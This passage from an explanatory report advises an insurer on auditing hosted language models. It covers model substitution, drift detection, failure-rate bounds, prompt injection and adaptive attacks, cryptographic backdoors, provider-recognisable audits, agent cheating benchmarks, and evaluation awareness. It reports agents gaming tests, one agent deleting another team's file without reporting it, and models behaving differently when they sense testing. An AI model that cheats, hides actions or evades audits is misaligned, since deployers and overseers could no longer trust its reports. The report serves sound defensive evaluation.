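Here $s_t(T)$ is the surprisal of token $t$, which is its negative log-probability under the claimed model at temperature $T$. $H_t(T)$ is the model's average surprisal at that point, and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ is the variance of that surprisal. The auditor chooses the temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shared shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the honest configurations would produce.

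TokenRhythm tested this on 26 endpoints that it judged honest from their documentation and a short probe. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one of the others, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. This exception matters because an older release is a natural choice for a host that wants to cut costs quietly.

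### Closed models and borrowed references

Both the rank test and API-TAIL require the auditor to run the claimed model. The insurer cannot do this with a closed model, because no outsider holds the weights. The MMD test needs only samples, but they must come from a trustworthy source. The insurer can compare the service's answers with those from another endpoint for the same model, or with answers it collected earlier.

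The provider's official endpoint is a reasonable reference for testing an intermediary. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used official endpoints to audit "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three of them on eight models each.

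The study's main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends chosen queries, converts the answers into numbers and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model but were unusually far from its official fingerprint.

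Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on six endpoints they had built themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions. For the MMD test, the figures were 4.7 percent and 18.7 percent. These error rates are too low to explain eleven mismatches out of 24. However, a closest match is weaker evidence of which substitute a service used, because the real one may not be in the database.

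A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee good service. All three services matched Gemini-2.5-flash, yet on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, that model scored 83.8 percent through Google's official API and about 37 percent through each of the resellers. A health insurer that checked only the model's identity would miss this drop. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent audit that covers newer models and somewhat more reputable sellers. It tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The audit used factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper possible substitutes get wrong, then compared each relay's accuracy with that of the official API at about the same time. The question design builds on *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by which facts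 they reliably get right or wrong.

The audit flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference between the groups was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07), and the relays were not a random sample. Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Seven combinations gained or lost a flag, so a single audit would have been unreliable for a fifth of them. Six relays were flagged both times.

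Some of these differences may have causes other than substitution. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. A relay that adds thousands of tokens of its own instructions could change the answers while using the right model, but whether a relay added text or misreported the number cannot be determined from the counts alone. Of the six relays where Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances, one had reported extra tokens, and it had charged for them.

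The insurer should be careful about applying these failure rates to itself, because Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and OpenRouter. A customer of a large cloud platform has a contract with an identifiable company, whereas the operators of 15 of the 17 shadow APIs did not disclose who they were. The audits are good evidence that substitution happens in the cheap, unofficial part of the market, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens elsewhere.

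These tests also do not check the model's own provider. If the provider quantized the model for everyone, the official endpoint and an honest reseller would both serve the quantized version, and their answers would agree. If the provider weakened answers for selected customers, as Anthropic briefly planned to do with Fable 5, comparing two accounts might detect it, but only if the provider treated those accounts differently. A customer who uses one of these endpoints as a reference has to trust the company that runs it.

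Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a way around this that requires the provider's help at the start. A trusted auditor gets access to each model once, and can later check it from the outside. Their method, SUMMARK, puts a watermark in the summary of the model's hidden reasoning:

1. For each model, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of vocabulary tokens.
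2. It trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, which makes the model use those tokens more often when it writes reasoning summaries. The final answers stay unmarked.
3. It measures how many of the chosen tokens normally appear in summaries of a given length.
4. When a customer later submits a summary, the auditor counts the tokens from the claimed model's set. It calculates a score $Z = (C - \mu)/\sigma$, where $C$ is the count and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the calibrated mean and standard deviation, and compares it with a threshold.

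In tests, SUMMARK reliably detected swaps between model families and between sizes within a family, with few false alarms and little effect on answer quality. It became less reliable when another model rewrote the summaries or when an attacker imitated the watermark. The scheme assumes that the provider uses the adapters but cannot extract them or the key.

SUMMARK's main weakness for the insurer is that it tests only the summary. A provider could pass the test by generating the summary with the expensive model and the answer with a cheap one. Anthropic already uses separate models for the two. The insurer would also need a way to link the summary to the answer, which SUMMARK's designers leave to other mechanisms.

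### Detecting change over time

The insurer can also compare the model's current outputs with its earlier ones. This requires only the provider's endpoint, not the model's weights or a second supplier. The comparison can show that the insurer's earlier tests may no longer apply, though it cannot confirm that the model was the right one to begin with.

A model's answers can change without any intent to deceive. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

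Running a large test every hour would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that a single letter is enough of a prompt if the API returns log-probabilities. Their method sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method repeats the request and averages the results for each token. The measure of change between two periods is

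$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s average log-probabilities in the two periods. A permutation test then gives a p-value, as before.

The researchers built a benchmark of 290 altered models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. On average, the log-probability test produced a larger statistic for a changed model than for an unchanged one 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $146 with the MMD test.

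They then monitored 189 live endpoints at ten companies for more than four months. They did not know when the models had really changed, so to limit false alarms they reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked four of the companies about earlier alarms, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly. The false-alarm rate on live services is therefore unknown.

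The strict rule would also miss some changes that matter. In the insurer's borderline claim, quantization changed the log-probabilities of "pay" and "refuse" by about 0.05 and 0.34, so $S$ is about 0.19, far below the threshold. To catch such shifts, a deployer would need to lower the threshold and investigate more false alarms.

The method's biggest limitation is that it needs log-probabilities, which only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned. Some providers have a reason to withhold them, since researchers have used them to extract details of proprietary models.

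The 2026 study, by several of the same researchers, removes this requirement. Its method, called B3IT, relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At very low temperatures, a tiny change in the model causes an obvious change in its output on a border input, where the two leading tokens have equal scores. Before the change, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If an update raises one score by 0.01, the odds between the tokens at a temperature of 1 become 1.01 to 1, a difference nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become $e^{10}$ to 1, about 22,000 to 1, and the lower-scoring token almost never appears.

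Exact ties should almost never happen in theory. In practice, rounding and small variations in the computation make them fairly common, and a customer can find them by trial and error:

1. It sends many very short prompts three times each, at the lowest temperature the API allows, and keeps five that produce more than one answer.
2. It sends each of these five prompts 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
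3. At each later check, it sends each prompt three times and compares the new mix with the old one.

Three answers per prompt is a very small sample. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. Averaging over five prompts helps, and in live monitoring the researchers also required a shift to last at least four days. The wait reduces false alarms, but the insurer would have processed more than 100,000 claims before it could confirm a change.

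Chauvin and colleagues scored 0.90 on an expanded version of the earlier benchmark, where random guessing scores 0.50, at a cost of about $2.20 a year. The MMD test cost $67 a year and scored 0.88, even after they tuned it. They also checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Most of these endpoints were cheap, and hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 a year for each.

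The method can fail when a model's reasoning is hidden. Two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock service did not return the reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token the model had generated. The insurer would face the same problem with any closed model that always reasons before answering.

### Pinned versions and announced changes

Many providers let customers pin a version by requesting a specific release instead of a general name that may move to a newer model. The log-probability study gives some reason to trust pinning at OpenAI. It found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the dated release `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, over a combined 6.9 years of tracking. It did find a suspected change in GPT-4o on Azure, which also serves OpenAI's models, between June and December 2025.

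The insurer should pin a version wherever it can, but it still relies on the company serving the model to keep the same version under that name. Pinning may not cover everything around the model, such as the serving software or added instructions, and it lasts only as long as the company keeps the release running. One of B3IT's eight alarms concerned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on Together AI, a name that includes a version number. Together AI's public changelog confirmed the cause. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. A customer that missed the notice could have kept using the old name without realising that another model was answering.

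Two more of the eight alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324, on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced on January 23 that it was redirecting this model to DeepSeek-V3.1, so these two hosts may have done the same, though the researchers found no notice from either.

An alarm does not show whether the service has become safer or more dangerous, and it may not even reflect a meaningful change. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service split up text. When behavior does differ, it can be safer or more harmful. In the shadow API audit, Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. With one jailbreak, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API and about 0.67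 through the resellers, so the unofficial services appeared safer. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one of the resellers. After an alarm, the insurer has to rerun its own tests on claims to find out whether the assistant now does its job better or worse.

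## Testing whether the model behaves safely in the deployer's own use

Even if the insurer could confirm which model was answering, it would still have to test whether that model handles claims properly. It can do much of this testing alone, without the weights or a reference model, because it has the policies, the claims and staff who know what a correct draft looks like. The difficulty is that it can check only a few thousand drafts but will rely on a million a month.

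### Building the test

The insurer should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results, because graders who decide afterwards tend to excuse borderline drafts. The definition should be specific enough for two people to reach the same verdict, such as "the draft cites an exclusion that does not appear in the customer's policy" rather than "the draft is unsafe."

Some failures are visible only across several drafts. To check for unequal treatment, the insurer can submit each claim twice, changing only the patient's age. In 1,000 pairs, the recommendation might differ in 15, with the older patient worse off in 12 and the younger in 3. Because the model samples its answers, a few differences will arise by chance, but these should hurt older and younger patients equally often. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time, so the insurer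 would have reason to look further.

For the main test, the insurer draws claims at random from recent traffic, including routine ones, so that the failure rate estimates how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. It also needs hostile inputs, such as documents written to manipulate the assistant, but it should score them separately because the failure rate on them depends on who wrote them and how hard the writers tried.

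The insurer then runs the whole application with the same system prompt, tools, settings and gateway as in production. The tools should act on copies of the databases, so that a mistake affects no real customer. Settings can matter a lot. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a comparison of how well 15 models resist attack, found that the success rate of attacks spread over several turns was almost 45 percentage points lower for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode on. A published score may therefore describe a configuration that the insurer does not use.

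Graders need the log of tool calls as well as the draft, or they will pass an assistant that guessed a policy limit correctly. Experienced handlers should grade at least part of the sample. A second model can grade the rest if the insurer checks its verdicts against the handlers'.

Finally, the insurer repeats the test whenever the model version, its own prompt, or a tool changes, or when its change-detection checks raise an alarm. Rerunning the old cases lets it easily compare results before and after. But if engineers have adjusted the prompt until those cases pass, they have fitted the assistant to the test, so the insurer needs new claims to estimate the failure rate.

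### The rule of three

Suppose the insurer runs $n$ independent trials, each with the same probability $p$ of failure. The chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

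This is the rule of three. For 3,000 clean trials, it gives the earlier bound of one in a thousand, or about 1,000 bad drafts a month. The test cannot distinguish a rate of zero from a rate just under that bound.

A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, or nearly 1,600 bad drafts a month. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many trials. To show that there are fewer than ten bad drafts a month, the insurer would need 300,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes per draft, handlers would need 25,000 hours to grade them, compared with 250 hours for the original 3,000.

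These figures assume perfect grading, independent trials, and a sample that resembles future traffic. Real tests usually fall short on all of these.

**Grader error.** If the grader catches only a fraction $s$ of the failures, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. With a grader that catches 60 percent, the insurer's bound rises from 1,000 possible failures to about 1,700. The insurer can estimate $s$ by mixing drafts with known faults into the real ones and measuring what fraction of them the grader catches.

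UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did something similar when it measured how often models cheat in its evaluations. It checked its automated monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its own tool found and it reported, but still warned that the tool could have missed some. Human review of flagged cases removes false alarms but cannot find the cases that the tool missed. Zhou and colleagues note that when a language model acts as judge, the results depend on its prompt and version, both of which change over time. If the insurer's judge is itself a closed model behind an API, a change in the score may come from a change in the judge.

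**Correlated cases.** Three thousand trials made from 300 claims, each reworded ten times, contain less information than 3,000 separate claims. If the assistant misreads one policy clause, it will probably misread it in all ten versions. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of versions of each claim and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,000 trials are worth about 545, and the bound rises to roughly 5,500 bad drafts a month.

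Suppose the insurer starts covering dental treatment after the test, and dental claims make up 5 percent of requests. The earlier clean trials give no bound for those claims, so the assistant could fail on all of them, producing 50,000 bad drafts a month. Just 150 clean dental trials would give a bound of 2 percent for that group, or 1,000 bad drafts a month.

The bound also assumes that the model behaves in a test as it does in production, which may be false if it can recognise the test.

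### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed. But a prompt that passes once may still fail one time in a thousand, and some prompts are much riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these differences in risk to predict failures that have not yet happened.

The method measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model produces the unwanted behavior in response to it. It then looks at how the largest of these probabilities grows as the set of prompts gets bigger. If $q_n$ is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a typical set of $n$, the study found that its logarithm follows a power law:

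$$-\log q_n \approx a\,n^{-b},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that the tester fits to a small sample.

For instance, the model might invent an exclusion once in 10,000 attempts on the worst of 100 claims, and once in 1,000 attempts on the worst of 1,000 claims. In base 10, $-\log q_n$ has fallen from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by 0.75. It would be 2.25 at 10,000 claims and about 1.69 at 100,000, where the model would fail on the worst claim about 2 percent of the time. An ordinary test of 1,000 claims, with one answer each, would probably have found no failures.

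When the researchers used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but a forecast of 50 failures would be consistent with anything from 5 to 500, and about one forecast in seven missed by more. The researchers also warn that the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation set. The insurer would be extrapolating from 1,000 claims to a million requests, a factor of 1,000 instead of the 100 tested in the study.

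*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) asks a related question, how likely it is that at least one of the next $n$ queries will carry a risk above some threshold $\tau$. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a risk at or below $\tau$, and queries arrive independently, the answer is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one claim in 100,000 had more than a 10 percent chance of producing a bad draft, the insurer would have about a 28 percent chance of receiving such a claim on any one day, and would almost certainly receive one within a month. The study tested its forecasts on 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 harmful requests 25 times each. Estimates from a random 30 percent of the queries reliably forecast the results for the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and could contain rewordings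 of the same requests.

A deployer's main obstacle is measuring the probabilities. When the failure is a single word, such as "refuse" on a claim that the insurer must pay, the insurer can use log-probabilities to detect a small risk without running the claim hundreds of times. An invented exclusion can take countless forms, so the insurer would have to run the same claim tens of thousands of times to measure a risk of one in 10,000 from text alone. Both methods also assume that future queries resemble the sample, so neither can predict what an attacker will do.

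### Hostile inputs

Some of the documents the assistant reads come from people with money at stake. A claimant could include text meant to make the model recommend payment. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads cause it to act against the deployer's wishes. If one wording in ten million had this effect, a random sample of practical size would almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster who found it could put it in every claim. Random sampling measures how often bad inputs turn up, so it doesn't account for attackers who search for them.

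Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by trying many times. In a public contest that Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran with the UK institute, participants tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models misbehave while acting as agents. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4 percent. If each attempt had that chance independently, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Cisco found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19 percent of the time in a single turn and 11.16 percent over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74 to 24.68 percent. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the longer attacks better than the single-turn ones.

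Many published defenses look strong because their designers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defenses against prompt injection, one that marks which text the model should trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. Zhou and colleagues report that attackers got past all twelve defenses in the study, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

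*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found the same thing. On one type of web agent, fixed attacks against a defense called SnapGuard succeeded 15.9 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. For another defense, DeAction, the rate was 70.4 percent with fixed attacks and rose by less than four points with adaptive ones. The defenses that scored best against fixed attacks tended to lose the most, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have badly misjudged the gap between the two products.

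An attack score is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66 percent at the largest budget tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The costs varied more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no general method of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,000. The insurer could likewise give its testers at least as much time and money as a successful fraud would repay.

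The deployer should also ask anyone selling a defense whether that defense has been tested against adaptive attackers. Of the 20 defenses of model behavior in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, only five had undergone a full adaptive evaluation, and eight had undergone none.

Controls outside the model have worked better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets the model had been told to protect. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three does not give a failure rate here, because the attacks were not a random sample of future ones. The filter's independence from the model's judgment is a better reason to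 trust it.

The insurer can use such controls where it can state a rule exactly. For example, its software could reject any draft that cites a clause missing from the customer's policy, and give the assistant no tool for making payments. A simple filter can't decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, so a human handler still has to.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

A deployer that cannot afford extensive testing can consult public results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. So far, 20 models have scores.

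*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

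The scores range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The provider's name is a poor guide to a model's score, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 8.0 percent. Scores can also differ between versions of one model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent.

Gaps as large as the one between Astra and Flash are too wide to be noise, but the order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show which scenarios the model cheated in. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated 4 percent of the time in every scenario. The insurer could probably ignore the first model's cheating if that scenario had nothing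 in common with claims work. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, which would help the insurer tell these cases apart.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but deployers cannot inspect every scenario to see how closely it resembles their own work. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, Faisal reports, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

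It is unclear how far the ranking carries over to claims handling. Instructions alone can change how much a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to. The insurer's own system prompt could similarly reduce cheating in one model and increase it in another.

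A model's behavior also depends on the other agents in the system. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, including many that rarely cheated alone. An insurer whose agents read each other's work may therefore greatly underestimate cheating if it tests the model only in solitary runs.

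Whether a model cheats also depends on the task. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic hold the seven best places in Gray Swan's cheating results, but The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that leading models from both companies took banned shortcuts in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests. Honesty on a task also doesn't imply resistance to attack. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, lists Gemini 4 Argon as the strongest model against prompt injection, with a 2.3 percent chance of compromise within 15 different attacks. The weakest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had a 94.3 percent chance.

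The tracker's results justify avoiding a model that cheats in half its runs, unless the insurer's own tests give strong evidence that it behaves differently on claims. The results are too imprecise to choose between a model that cheats in 1 percent of runs and one that cheats in 4 percent. Testing both models on a few hundred of the insurer's own claims would be a better basis for that decision.

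### Permission to test

A deployer may need the provider's permission for some of these tests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. As of February 2025, leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, including jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. Researchers who broke the terms risked legal action or the loss of their accounts, and companies had suspended some researchers who reported flaws.

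Running ordinary claims through the assistant looks like normal use, so such terms are unlikely to affect the insurer's main test. The hostile test inputs are more of a problem, because a safety classifier may be unable to distinguish them from a real attack. If the classifier blocked an input, the insurer wouldn't learn how the model would have responded. If the provider suspended the account, the real claims assistant might stop working too. The insurer should therefore get written permission for a defined set of tests, ideally in its contract and before it depends on the service.

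The Stanford brief proposes a more general solution, a safe harbor under which developers would protect people who test their systems in good faith. Traditional software security already has similar protections through voluntary promises from companies, established rules for disclosing flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for similar protection for AI evaluation. Stanford HAI argues that a safe harbor would make evaluations more numerous, diverse and independent of the companies whose products are being tested.

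Deciding who qualifies is the hard part, because someone who wants help with a weapon can also claim to be a researcher. That gives developers a reason to ask who is testing and why, but it is a weak reason to refuse a known customer that wants to attack its own claims assistant with its own test documents.

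## Hidden behavior that input-output tests can miss

Even with permission to test, the insurer can only find behavior that its own inputs bring out. A backdoor is the hardest case. Suppose someone with a hand in training made the model recommend payment whenever a claim contains three particular tokens in a row. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers is

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}.$$

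Trying them all would take about ten million years at the insurer's normal rate of a million requests a month, or four years at a million requests a second. At a tenth of a cent per request, it would cost $125 billion.

The search is far easier if part of the trigger has part of the effect, and this matters more than the trigger's length. If each correct token in its correct position makes "pay" slightly more likely by itself, an insurer with access to log-probabilities could find the three tokens one at a time, in at most 150,000 tries.

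### Backdoors that no tester can find

Cryptographers have proved that a backdoor need not leak at all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a company that trains a classifier for a customer and wants secret control over its decisions. Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them:

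1. The company trains an ordinary classifier $h$.
2. It builds an altered version, $\tilde h$, that contains the public key and checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest.
3. To control a decision, the company uses the secret key to work a signature into the input through small changes.

The altered classifier therefore behaves as follows:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the output the company wants} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

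Even a customer who can query both versions has a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. Any such input contains a valid signature, so the customer would have to forge one without the secret key. At a common level of security, the best known way to do that takes around $2^{128}$ steps. Capturing an input that the company signed doesn't help much either, because the customer can't use its signature to make new ones.

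The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, that the tester has limited computing power and sees only inputs and outputs, and that inputs have room for a signature. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. A second construction prevents this for certain simple networks. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can then distinguish the resulting weights from honestly trained ones, even if the tester has the training data. That proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard.

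None of this makes it likely that the insurer's model has a backdoor. The theorem concerns what a malicious trainer could build, and the paper's classifiers are much simpler than a commercial language model, although Draguns and colleagues later built a cryptographic backdoor into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). The theorem also doesn't cover unwanted behavior that a model learns by accident. No secret key hides that behavior, so it may well show up in the model's outputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment in its models as low. The insurer has no particular reason to doubt this rating, but it cannot check it by querying the model.

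But it can limit what a triggered model could do. If a handler must approve each payment, a backdoor can only produce a bad recommendation, which the handler may catch. Software that copies diagnosis codes and amounts into a fixed form before the model reads them might also remove a hidden signature, although an attacker who knew the form could try to fit one into its fields.

### Audits that a provider can recognise

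A provider can hide behavior without cryptography. As with model substitution, it can give good answers to requests that look like tests and worse answers to other requests. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

There is a general limit on what an audit can achieve against such a provider. Compare the record of answers that the auditor would collect from an honest provider with the record it would collect from a manipulative one. For any statistical test,

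$$\text{power} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two records. If the manipulative provider recognises every test request, the two distributions are identical and the distance is zero. The auditor might as well toss a coin, however many questions it asks.

Providers rarely recognize every test request, and the auditor learns from the ones they miss. Suppose the provider mistakes a fraction $r$ of test requests for ordinary traffic. Then only about $rn$ of $n$ clean trials are informative, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of $3/(rn)$ instead of $3/n$. If $r$ is 1%, only about 30 of the insurer's 3,000 clean trials are informative, and its upper bound rises from 1,000 bad drafts a month to about 100,000.

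Some theorists have studied a slightly weaker opponent, which cannot change the answers it gave the auditor but can change how its model responds to any other input. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate holds for every model consistent with the recorded answers.

The more flexible a provider's model is, the less its answers to test questions constrain its other decisions. If the model approves every claim below a single threshold, twenty well-chosen questions are enough to find that threshold among a million possible amounts, and the provider cannot then move it without contradicting one of its answers. If the model can fit any pattern, the provider could answer 3,000 questions about a million claims and still change its decision on the other 997,000 without contradicting any of its answers.

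Godinot, Tredan and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* If a platform's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions can beat random sampling at estimating properties such as demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a favorable decision. Large language models are extremely flexible, so the insurer has little reason to expect carefully chosen questions to work much better than random ones.

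The insurer would do better to grade answers it has already received. The provider gave those answers during ordinary paid use, before anyone had chosen which ones to examine, so it couldn't tell which would be audited. A random sample of last month's drafts is therefore good evidence about last month's service, even if the provider is dishonest. However, the sample covers only the claims that actually arrived, and the insurer gets this evidence only after relying on the drafts.

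### Models that recognise tests

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort results even when the provider is honest. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases in the institute's pre-release test. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

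In its own automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internals to try to measure whether the model acted on the thought that it was being tested, rather than just considering it. The readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

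Without that estimate, a low failure rate is hard to interpret. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which awareness affects the model's behavior. If it fails at a rate $f_1$ in those runs and $f_0$ in the others, the observed rate is

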